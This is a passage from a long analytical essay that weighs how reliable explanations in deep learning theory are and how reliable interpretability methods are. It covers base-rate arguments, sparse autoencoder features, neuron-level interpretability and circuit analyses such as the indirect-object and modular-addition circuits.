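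Worrall's idea is a weaker defense of the other explanations. The equation that relates a network's training to its tangent kernel is still correct, as are the theorems about capacity, but these are mathematical results that no experiment could have overturned. The claim that they explained practical networks failed. The covariate-shift explanation had no agreed equation to preserve.

Selective realists believe only the parts of a theory that produced its success. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, a central question in the debate is whether some parts of theories are more likely to survive than others. In Ioffe and Szegedy's paper, a good candidate for such a part is the observation that a normalized unit's output doesn't depend on the scale of its weights. Current explanations still include this observation, but not the paper's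 claim about covariate shift.

A common objection is that philosophers identify the important parts of a theory only after they know which ones survived. Laudan also argued that if evidence supports only some parts of a theory, the theory can be very successful and still be wrong about its central claims. Deep learning researchers have an advantage over historians because they can change one part of a system and retrain it. Santurkar and colleagues did this when they kept normalization but made the layer inputs unstable, so they didn't have to wait to learn which parts of the explanation would last.

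### The base-rate objection

Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argues that Laudan's conclusion wouldn't follow even if all his examples were correct, so realists don't need to dispute them. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, use a medical test to illustrate the problem. The test detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, about 51 in 1,000 will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. Most positive results are wrong because the disease is rare, even though the test is fairly accurate.

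Success could be a similar test for whether a theory is true. Suppose that every true theory succeeds and 5% of false ones do. If past scientists proposed 120 false theories for every true one, six false theories would succeed for every true one, the ratio Laudan guessed. But if half of today's theories are true and 5% of false ones still succeed, about 95% of today's successful theories are true. Laudan's ratio may therefore show only that true theories used to be rare.

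Magnus and Callender make the same objection to the realists' argument. Without knowing what share of theories is true, nobody can conclude from a theory's success that it is probably true. They doubt anyone could find this share, partly because theories are hard to count. It is unclear, for example, how many theories the many versions of Newtonian mechanics amount to. They recommend replacing "wholesale" arguments about science in general with "retail" arguments about particular claims. Physicists made a retail argument when they used experiments on the random motion of small particles to show that atoms exist.

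Devitt (2019), in *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy*, replies that realists defend only well-established theories, so the proportion of all current theories that are true is irrelevant. This reply would apply to few explanations of deep learning, since researchers still dispute most of the important ones. Magnus and Callender's advice is easier to follow, because testing a particular claim about a small network often takes few resources.

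### Four common assumptions

A fair estimate of the failure rate would need a sample of explanations chosen for some reason other than having failed. Goldblum and colleagues came closer to this than most when they picked four assumptions common among theorists or practitioners and tested them all, mainly on CIFAR-10.

One theory was that large networks have hardly any poor local minima. Goldblum and colleagues proved that a multilayer ReLU network inherits the local minima of simpler linear classifiers. Their proof adds constants, called biases, large enough to keep every unit's input positive on all the training examples. The ReLUs then change nothing, so the network is linear on those examples and stays linear after any small change to its weights. In an experiment, adding 20 to the initial biases trapped training at a loss of 2.33, about the same as guessing among the ten categories. This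 shows that poor minima are easy to reach from unusual starting points, but not how common they are. Goldblum and colleagues suggest that training usually avoids them because engineers have refined starting weights and training methods over many years.

Experiments by Goldblum and colleagues had contradicted the idea that smaller weights are always better. Most of the networks they tested used batch normalization, which makes the scale of many weights irrelevant, so they repeated the test without it. A version of ResNet-20 reached 91.42% accuracy with weight decay and 91.55% with a penalty that favoured larger weights. Without either penalty it did no better than chance. The difference between the two accuracies is less than twice its standard error, so this experiment shows that somewhat larger weights did no harm, but not that they helped.

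To test the theory of wide networks, Goldblum and colleagues measured the tangent kernel on 25 images before and after training, ignoring changes in its overall scale. In plain convolutional networks, the two kernels were very similar when the network was wide, as the theory suggests. In residual networks the trend reversed, and the kernel changed more as the network got wider. The reversal disappeared when they removed either batch normalization or the skip connections, which carry each block's input past the block. The result shows that making a practical network wider need not bring it closer to the kernel theorem's limit, though it doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a different set-up.

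The fourth assumption concerned rank, the number of independent directions in a layer's weight matrix. Some theorists expected networks with low-rank layers to generalize better and to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to cause errors. Goldblum and colleagues adjusted the rank of trained ResNet-18s and then measured their accuracy on ordinary images and on images under attack:

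| Training | Rank | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Unadjusted | 94.66% | 31.98% |
| Standard | Lowered | 94.44% | 31.53% |
| Standard | Raised | 93.66% | 22.01% |
| On attacked images | Unadjusted | 79.37% | 74.27% |
| On attacked images | Lowered | 78.34% | 73.19% |
| On attacked images | Raised | 80.00% | 74.92% |

Lowering the rank never helped, which counts against the assumption. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that rank plays little or no role, but this conclusion is too strong for the standard networks, where raising the rank cut accuracy under attack by ten percentage points.

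### A wider tally

None of the four assumptions survived intact, but researchers who set out to compare theory with practice may choose claims that they already doubt. A wider list should also include explanations that have held up. The table gives seven explanations in addition to the six famous ones about capacity, covariate shift, flat minima, lottery tickets, fixed kernels and compression:

| Explanation | Current standing |
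|---|---|
| Training avoids poor minima because large networks have hardly any | Doubtful, since they are easy to construct |
| Weight decay helps because smaller weights generalize better | Contradicted in several image classifiers |
| Low-rank layers improve generalization and resistance to attack | Unsupported in the image classifiers tested |
| Deep sigmoid networks train slowly because their gradients vanish | Survives |
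| The scale of a network's output determines how much its features change | Survives |
| Learning rate and batch size can rise together because this leaves the training path nearly unchanged | Survives up to some batch size |
| Sharpness stops near 2/η because oscillation pushes the weights towards flatter regions | Survives for training on all the data at once |

The vanishing-gradient explanation, which Sepp Hochreiter described in his 1991 thesis, follows from how networks compute gradients. Passing a gradient back through a sigmoid unit multiplies it by the slope of the sigmoid, which is never more than ¼. If all the weights on a path through ten such units are 1, the gradient shrinks by a factor of at least 4¹⁰, or about a million. The explanation also suggests a remedy, since a ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive inputs and doesn't shrink the gradient there.

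Simon and colleagues illustrate the effect of output scale by training a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with those of the three units. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. Experiments on larger networks show the same effect, including those in which Chizat and colleagues made VGG-11 "lazy", meaning that its weights barely moved during training.

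All six famous explanations failed at least in part, compared with nine in thirteen on the longer list. Neither figure is an estimate of the true failure rate, because the surviving explanations were chosen for having survived. Another author could also get a different proportion by choosing other examples or by splitting flat minima into several claims.

The surviving explanations all concern how training proceeds, and most state a numerical relation that an experiment could have contradicted. Five of the nine failed explanations were about why networks generalize. With so few examples, this pattern could be a coincidence, but it suggests that a new explanation of generalization deserves more suspicion than a new explanation of training.

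### The severity of the tests

A severe test is one that a claim would probably fail if it were false, so passing it is evidence that the claim is true. Suppose researchers have proposed 100 explanations, of which 30 are true, and test them all. If the test rejects 80% of the false explanations and mistakenly rejects 10% of the true ones, 14 false and 27 true explanations survive. Passing the test therefore raises an explanation's chance of being true from 30% to 66% (27 out of 41).

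Now suppose the test rejects only 20% of the false explanations. Then 56 false ones survive along with the same 27 true ones, and a survivor has only a 33% chance of being true (27 out of 83), hardly better than the 30% chance before the test.

| True explanations out of 100 | False ones rejected | Total rejected | Survivors that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80% | 59 | 66% |
| 30 | 20% | 17 | 33% |
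| 10 | 80% | 73 | 33% |

The severe test produces 59 failures and the weak one only 17, yet explanations that survive the severe test are twice as likely to be true. A long list of failed explanations can therefore be a sign that a field tests its ideas well. The share of true explanations matters too. If only 10 of the 100 are true, as in the last row, an explanation that survives even the severe test has a 33% chance of being true. Further tests can make up for a low share. If 30 are true, a second, equally severe test whose errors are independent of the first's would raise the chance from 66% to about 90%.

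Nobody knows the real percentages, and the example doesn't account for the many explanations that are partly true. Philosophers also disagree about whether passing a severe test can justify a claim without any estimate of how often such claims are true. Dethier's *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* reviews one such dispute and concludes that the arguments for relying on severity alone are unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already accept it.

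Researchers can still estimate how severe a test is by applying it to explanations they know are false. For example, if even Jeffares and van der Schaar's count of prime-numbered weights can track both double descent and grokking, then tracking them is a weak test. The random-label experiments were a more severe test because they could rule out any measure of capacity that took the same value whether a network had learned or memorized.

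Mayo's *Taboos of Induction and Falsification* (2020) argues that evidence can support a theory even if scientists obtained it before they proposed the theory. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity explained it, and it was still strong evidence for the theory. Another standard is whether scientists used the data to construct or choose the theory. By this standard, an explanation of double descent gains little support from the curves that its inventors designed it to fit, but it can gain support from older results that they didn't use to construct or choose it.

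### Is a predictive theory emerging?

Simon and colleagues argued in April 2026 that a theory of deep learning that makes testable numerical predictions is starting to emerge. They call it learning mechanics, after branches of physics such as statistical mechanics, which describes a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking each molecule. Learning mechanics would describe overall quantities such as loss and sharpness, and would predict what usually happens in training instead of proving what must happen in the worst case.

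They offer five kinds of evidence: simple models that theorists can solve exactly, informative limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, a better understanding of hyperparameters, and patterns that recur in very different networks. Some of this work has passed tests that a false account would be unlikely to pass by luck. In 2025, Cohen and colleagues showed that for several training methods that use all the data at once, a smooth path with a penalty on curvature closely matches the whole path the weights take in realistic networks.

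Other parts are less secure. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that different networks learn to represent their inputs in similar ways, but they acknowledge that this depends on how researchers measure similarity. They also propose a "Discretization Hypothesis", which holds that practical networks approximate infinitely large ones and that finite size generally makes them worse. They say it would be false if finite size provided some general benefit that nothing else could. Ordinary networks have beaten their infinite-width kernels on CIFAR-10, which might count against the hypothesis, though a defender can answer that the kernel is the wrong infinite limit. Simon and colleagues concede that they have not yet made the hypothesis precise, and it will be hard to refute until someone specifies the right limit.

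Critics say that decades of theory have produced little. Some defenders of deep learning theory reply that deep learning's practical success is recent and has given theorists many new regularities to explain. These defenders also expect partial theories to be useful long before anyone can explain a whole language model.

*Quick paper review*, a critical response on the AI Alignment Forum, finds the case for some kind of theory stronger than the case for its usefulness or breadth. It objects that research in this area has mostly explained already known facts and has given engineers little apart from scaling rules such as μP, which they could have found by experiment or with simple models. It also objects that learning mechanics doesn't try to discover which algorithms a particular network has learned.

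The complaint about known facts is only partly fair. The explanation of why sharpness levels off near 2/η was designed to explain that plateau, so the plateau gives it little support. Its detailed predictions about the path of the weights give it much more. The objection about breadth is stronger, and Simon and colleagues largely accept it, since they leave the meaning of a model's internal parts to mechanistic interpretability. Nguyen makes the related point that deep learning's known regularities usually hold only in closely related settings. Gravity, by comparison, explains both falling objects and the Moon's orbit.

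*Thoughts on learning mechanics*, by a researcher in the area, is more sympathetic but shares some of these doubts. Its author has not yet found a satisfying theory of what makes real-world data learnable, and suspects that flatness is a proxy for some more basic property of networks that generalize.

Scaling laws could provide a clearer test of the programme. A language model's loss falls in a regular way as developers increase its size, its training data or the computation used to train it. In the simplest form, with C for the amount of computation:

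loss = A × C^(−α)

If α is 0.05, ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by about 0.89. Researchers currently find α by training models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. Simon and colleagues say that predicting such exponents from first principles would be a decisive test of any theory of scaling. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* also describes this as a valuable goal, because the exponent depends on the data, the architecture and the training method. No theory can yet reliably predict these exponents in realistic settings.

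## Are the features found inside today's models real?

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that seem to have most influenced a classifier's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones and found that some kinds of saliency map barely changed. A network with random weights has learned nothing about images, so those maps could not have shown what the trained network had learned, however convincing they looked.

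Researchers now claim to find concepts, called features, inside language models. Some features clearly affect what a model writes. But the usual scores for judging features are weak tests, because features from random networks can score about as well. Which features researchers find also depends partly on chance. In 2026 several researchers also challenged the theory that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts, which is the basis for the main method of finding features.

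### Concepts as directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer it represents a token by an activation vector, a list of numbers. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, and an activation vector is a weighted sum of such directions:

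x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

The weight aⱼ is zero if concept j is absent. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) quotes a more exact version of the hypothesis by Chris Olah of Anthropic. In this version, a model combines concepts by adding their vectors, and a longer vector means a stronger or more certain concept. A text that is clearly about Monday should therefore have a larger weight on the Monday direction than an ambiguous one.

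Many neurons, the individual units in a network's hidden layers, seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things instead of each representing one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in an early Inception network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

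Two neurons can hold three features if the features point in directions 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the network takes the inner product of the activation vector with that feature's direction and replaces a negative result with zero, as a ReLU does. Suppose every active feature has a weight of 1:

| Active features | Activation vector | Readings for features 1, 2 and 3 |
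|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone can be recovered perfectly, but two active at once interfere, and all three cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning rarely active. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only about 1% of the cases where any is active. Someone who studied only the first neuron would find that it responds to all three features.

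Spaces with more dimensions have room for many more features. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have an inner product of only about 0.02, so tens of thousands of features can share the space with little interference if few are active at once.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If superposition is right, researchers need to recover the directions without knowing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes a strength zⱼ for each dictionary item, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions dⱼ:

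z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Here W, b and c are learned, like the directions. Training minimizes the average of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term penalizes errors in the rewritten activations. The second penalizes using many items, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. For example, the activation (−0.5, 0.87) is feature 2 alone. A dictionary of directions along the two neurons' axes reproduces it with strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37λ. If the dictionary contains f₂, one item with a strength of 1 is enough, and the penalty is only λ. Training therefore favours the dictionary that contains the true feature.

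Every direction must have a length of 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty without changing its output by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. Rescaling a ReLU network similarly changes its sharpness without changing its function. A popular version, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths.

To interpret a feature, researchers usually show a language model the texts that most activate that feature and ask for a description. They then test whether a language model can use the description to predict where the feature is active. In early results from Anthropic's one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 on a 14-point scale of interpretability, while the median feature scored 12. Anthropic later scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

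### Features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the saliency-map check to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the activations of the finished models, the same models before training, and models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token. They then had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions.

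In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control did little better than chance. In smaller models, the random versions scored worse relative to the trained ones, which fits Anthropic's earlier finding that such scores could distinguish trained one-layer models from random ones.

Random networks can have interpretable features because language is already sparse, since any particular word or topic is absent from most texts. If the input is a weighted sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a random weight matrix W gives

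Wx = a₁(Wf₁) + a₂(Wf₂) + … + aₘ(Wfₘ)

A random network changes the directions that represent its input, but the same few weights on those directions remain nonzero. An autoencoder can therefore find patterns that come from the text and not from anything the model learned. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks might also make their inputs sparser, but they leave open whether preserving or increasing sparsity matters more.

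The features of trained models may still be meaningful despite this result. In random models, even late-layer features mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, whereas later features in trained models depended less on particular tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The standard scores missed this difference. The paper's original title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, drew attention to the method, but the present one more accurately identifies the scores as the problem.

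### Dictionaries that barely learn

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation vector from about 20 of them. When all features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs reproduced about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features; one of these three designs found only three features. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four designs reproduced 71% of the variance, but TopK found only 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well without finding most of the features that generated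 them, even when the data is built to have superposition.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with ones whose training was restricted. In one version, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values. In a milder version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, the milder version did almost as well as full training. It scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90, and reproduced 79% of the variance, compared with 85%. At editing facts it scored slightly higher, 0.73 compared with 0.72. An edit succeeds if, for example, the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak.

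However, these directions were less random than they sound. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 with an unrelated target, about 30 times the typical similarity between random directions in this model. The milder version could therefore learn a lot. Completely fixed directions did clearly worse, reproducing 58% of the variance and scoring about 0.6 for editing.

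Autoencoders with fixed directions did as well as trained ones on another test, in which Korznikov and colleagues picked the single feature that best detected a given concept. Both were about 70% accurate. A dictionary of 73,728 features will contain some that match a concept by chance. The researchers suspect that autoencoders may themselves be in a form of lazy training, reducing their loss while their directions stay close to where they started. They present their results as criticism of the tests, not a verdict on the method.

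### Comparison with simple probes

Another way to test features is to see whether they are useful. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues did this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) using probes, which are small classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activations. If features match the concepts a model uses, a probe built on a few of them should need less data than one built on raw activations, or perform better when the data is bad.

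One study tested whether feature-based probes improve on standard ones, using 113 yes-or-no tasks such as predicting whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, it used validation data to choose the best of five standard types of probe, then repeated the choice with feature-based probes included and compared the two chosen probes on test data. With plenty of data, the second procedure chose a feature-based probe for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Including feature-based probes gave no average improvement with few examples or unbalanced classes either. In direct comparisons with a standard probe, feature-based probes showed no advantage when some labels were wrong and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

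One task was to detect the phrase "living room", with test sentences in other languages. The probe used eight features, including one that responded to mentions of living rooms and one that responded to objects and materials from scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved the results a little. The feature descriptions were useful here, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could give many of the same insights.

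In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results. Its feature-based probes were worse than ordinary ones at detecting harmful requests in new kinds of prompt, and the team decided to work less on sparse autoencoders.

These tests measure whether features are useful more directly than whether they are real. A real feature can make a poor detector if the autoencoder splits a concept into several narrower ones or loses information when it reconstructs the activations. But the tests remove one of the better reasons to believe the features are real, which was that a dictionary of the model's own concepts should give its users an advantage.

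### Different features from different seeds

If a model had one true set of features, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find roughly the same set. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a counterpart in the other to maximize average similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same counterpart.

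In Pythia-160M, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features each had 42% of their features in common. In Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,000 features shared only 30%. Some of the unshared features were meaningful. For example, one responded to definite articles and similar words in formal legal text, and its description scored 0.91. Its closest counterpart in the other dictionary responded to punctuation and short linking words. Even when nine Pythia dictionaries were compared, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others.

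The overlap depends on the autoencoder's design. Autoencoders trained with the sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries had found over 90% agreement. This complicates the choice of method, because TopK autoencoders recovered the most features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

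A later study makes the disagreement look less serious. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reproduce the activations and preserve the model's predictions, while removing an unstable one made little difference. The unstable features came from regions of the space that did reappear, because two autoencoders can divide the same few dimensions into different features. On this evidence, the regions are a property of the model, though the individual unstable features depend partly on the random seed.

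### Does steering show that a feature is real?

The best-known success of sparse autoencoders is steering, or changing a model's behaviour by changing the strength of a feature. In a public demonstration described in Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability*, Anthropic kept Claude's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge artificially strong. Kantamneni and colleagues list other studies, in which researchers used features to remove a bias from a classifier and, with few labelled examples, to stop a model from writing a certain kind of code. Each of these studies examined one case in detail.

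Steering is better evidence than a good description, because it shows that a direction affects what the model does. But the model might not use that direction as a concept when it isn't being steered. Hugging Face's *J-Space* suggests also asking for evidence that the same representation plays the same role in different contexts and operations.

Hewitt shows why a causal effect is not enough to establish that a feature is real. In one experiment, adding a single vector to a model's activations steered it towards four different tasks, such as writing in a negative tone, depending on the vector's length. In another experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards their own task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third one. In these cases, a longer vector did not mean more of the same concept, and adding vectors did not combine their concepts.

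Hewitt optimized these vectors for the purpose, so a defender of the hypothesis can object that the model would never produce them itself. Hewitt replies that directions from autoencoders are no more natural, and invites critics to define "natural" precisely. The objection still has some force, because finding some strange directions does not show that every direction is strange, and Hewitt grants that some may behave linearly. The experiments contradict the general hypothesis, but many features could still be linear.

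### The return to neurons

Sparse autoencoders seemed necessary because individual neurons seemed to mix too many unrelated features to be interpretable. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that this impression was mistaken. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the original example of superposition, an image-network circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread across unrelated dog neurons. The researchers assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from this combination, but Cammarata now says that nothing does.

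Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, where researchers had found many of the confusing neurons, using later improvements to its architecture. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version, which had the same size and training data. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated things.

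In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Many neurons that seem to respond to a mixture of things turn out to respond to extensions of one concept. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

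The example also shows the estimate's main weakness, its dependence on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the figure as a rough guide. But a researcher who looks hard enough can link many pairs of concepts, so the claim needs tests that do not rely on someone's judgement of what is related. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* gives an earlier reason for caution. It describes an architecture change that raised the share of readily interpretable neurons from 35% to 60%, possibly by making other features harder to find.

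*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more objective tests in a companion study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. Descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text, and Korznikov and colleagues' barely trained dictionaries scored 0.87 on a similar one. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

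Tigges and colleagues also found that removing the weakest 92% of activations in the chosen subnetworks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 models. As models in the Gemma 3 family grew from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, the share of neurons they needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In Tigges and colleagues' own model, the share kept rises from 8% to about 18% if one includes an always-active subnetwork that they had left untouched. These results make a complete explanation of a large model look much longer, but neither measurement of sparsity tests the claim that each neuron has one job.

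Researchers outside Goodfire have reached similar conclusions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron contributes "John" to the output, as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist.

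Each time a neuron fires, it adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running total. If it stood for several unrelated concepts, it would tend to add them all whenever it fired. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is better evidence against neurons mixing concepts than a list of the inputs that activate them. But they read the outputs with the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues designed to reveal concepts that a model is ready to put into words (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). The J-lens may miss other concepts.

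Neurons have also been tested for usefulness, a test on which autoencoder features did poorly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons need no extra training, so matching a trained method would be an achievement. But in detecting harmful text, the neurons did better than a keyword search and, like autoencoder features, usually worse than simple classifiers trained on labelled examples.

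### What is left of superposition

The 2026 results narrow the superposition hypothesis but do not refute it. They are strong evidence against the view that most neurons in modern models are arbitrary mixtures. They provide much less evidence about the residual stream, the running total to which the neurons add their outputs. A language model has many more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors cannot all be perpendicular. If most of those neurons stand for different concepts, the concepts must overlap in the stream.

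In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) defends this division. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a model near its full capacity, because the need for compression is greatest there. In the neurons, Linsefors argues, superposition would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors also cites a method of breaking models into components that found fewer active components than neurons. If neurons had several unrelated functions, the method should have found more components than neurons. These arguments rest partly on toy models, and nobody has yet shown where the boundary lies in a large model.

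If the division is right, sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream still have a purpose, while those trained on neurons may be solving a problem that hardly exists. In either case, the features an autoencoder finds may not be the ones the model uses, since some designs failed on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data even though superposition was present.

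## Do circuit analyses find the mechanism a model uses?

To explain a behaviour, researchers have to show how a model's parts work together, because even a real feature explains little on its own. They call the subset of parts that carries out a particular computation a circuit. In small networks, the best circuit analyses have passed much harder tests than most early theories of training faced. The evidence is weaker in language models, because the results depend on how researchers run the tests, and several different circuits may pass the same test.

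### Patching a sentence

GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues looked for the circuit responsible among the model's 144 attention heads, which move information from one token to another. They measured the model's preference by the difference between its scores, or logits, for the two names. The difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

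Their main tool was a form of activation patching, which replaces part of a model's activity with its activity on a different input:

1. Run the model on the sentence and record its preference for "Mary".
2. Run it on the same sentence with three unrelated names, and save the output of one attention head.
3. Run the original sentence again, but replace what that head sends directly to the model's final prediction with the saved output.
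4. Measure how far the preference for "Mary" has fallen.

Patching most heads had little effect, but patching three heads in late layers greatly reduced the preference for the right name, and patching two others increased it. The first three attended most to the right name and copied whatever name they attended to, so Wang and colleagues called them name movers. They then worked backwards in the same way and found four heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and earlier heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads, and its algorithm is to find the names, discard the repeated one and output the remaining one.

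### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is faithful if it can do the task about as well as the whole model. To test this, researchers ablate, or remove the contribution of, everything outside the circuit. Setting activations to zero can disrupt a model that relies on their usual values, so Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each attention head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences with unrelated names. This removes information about which names appear but keeps the information that a name should come next. The circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. However, they ablated only attention heads and left the model's other layers in place, and the model fails at the task without most of those layers.

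A faithfulness test can also miss parts of the mechanism. If a model has two identical circuits and needs only one, either will seem sufficient. Wang and colleagues found similar redundancy in GPT-2. When they knocked out all three name movers, the preference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over.

They therefore also tested completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to respond similarly when both lose the same heads. The circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups with the same function. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original preference. A simpler circuit without the backup heads did worse on the random and whole-group tests. Yet it scored closer to the model on the original task, coming within 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. A high faithfulness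 score is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found the whole mechanism.

The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating the right name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated the wrong name, John, the rate was 0.4%, so the longer text was not the cause. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

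### Addition on a clock

The strongest case for circuit analysis comes from modular addition, the task in which small Transformers show grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a one-layer Transformer adds numbers modulo 113 by placing them around circles and adding their angles.

A clock works the same way with 12 numbers. Each number n has an angle of 30n degrees, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them with the standard identities:

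cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 10 and 3, these give 0.87 and 0.5, the cosine and sine of 30°, which is the angle for 1. The network then scores each candidate answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. One circle barely separates the right answer from its neighbours, so the network uses several circles with different spacing and adds the scores. With a second circle on which consecutive numbers are 150° apart, some of the scores for 10 + 3 are:

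| Candidate answer | First circle | Second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

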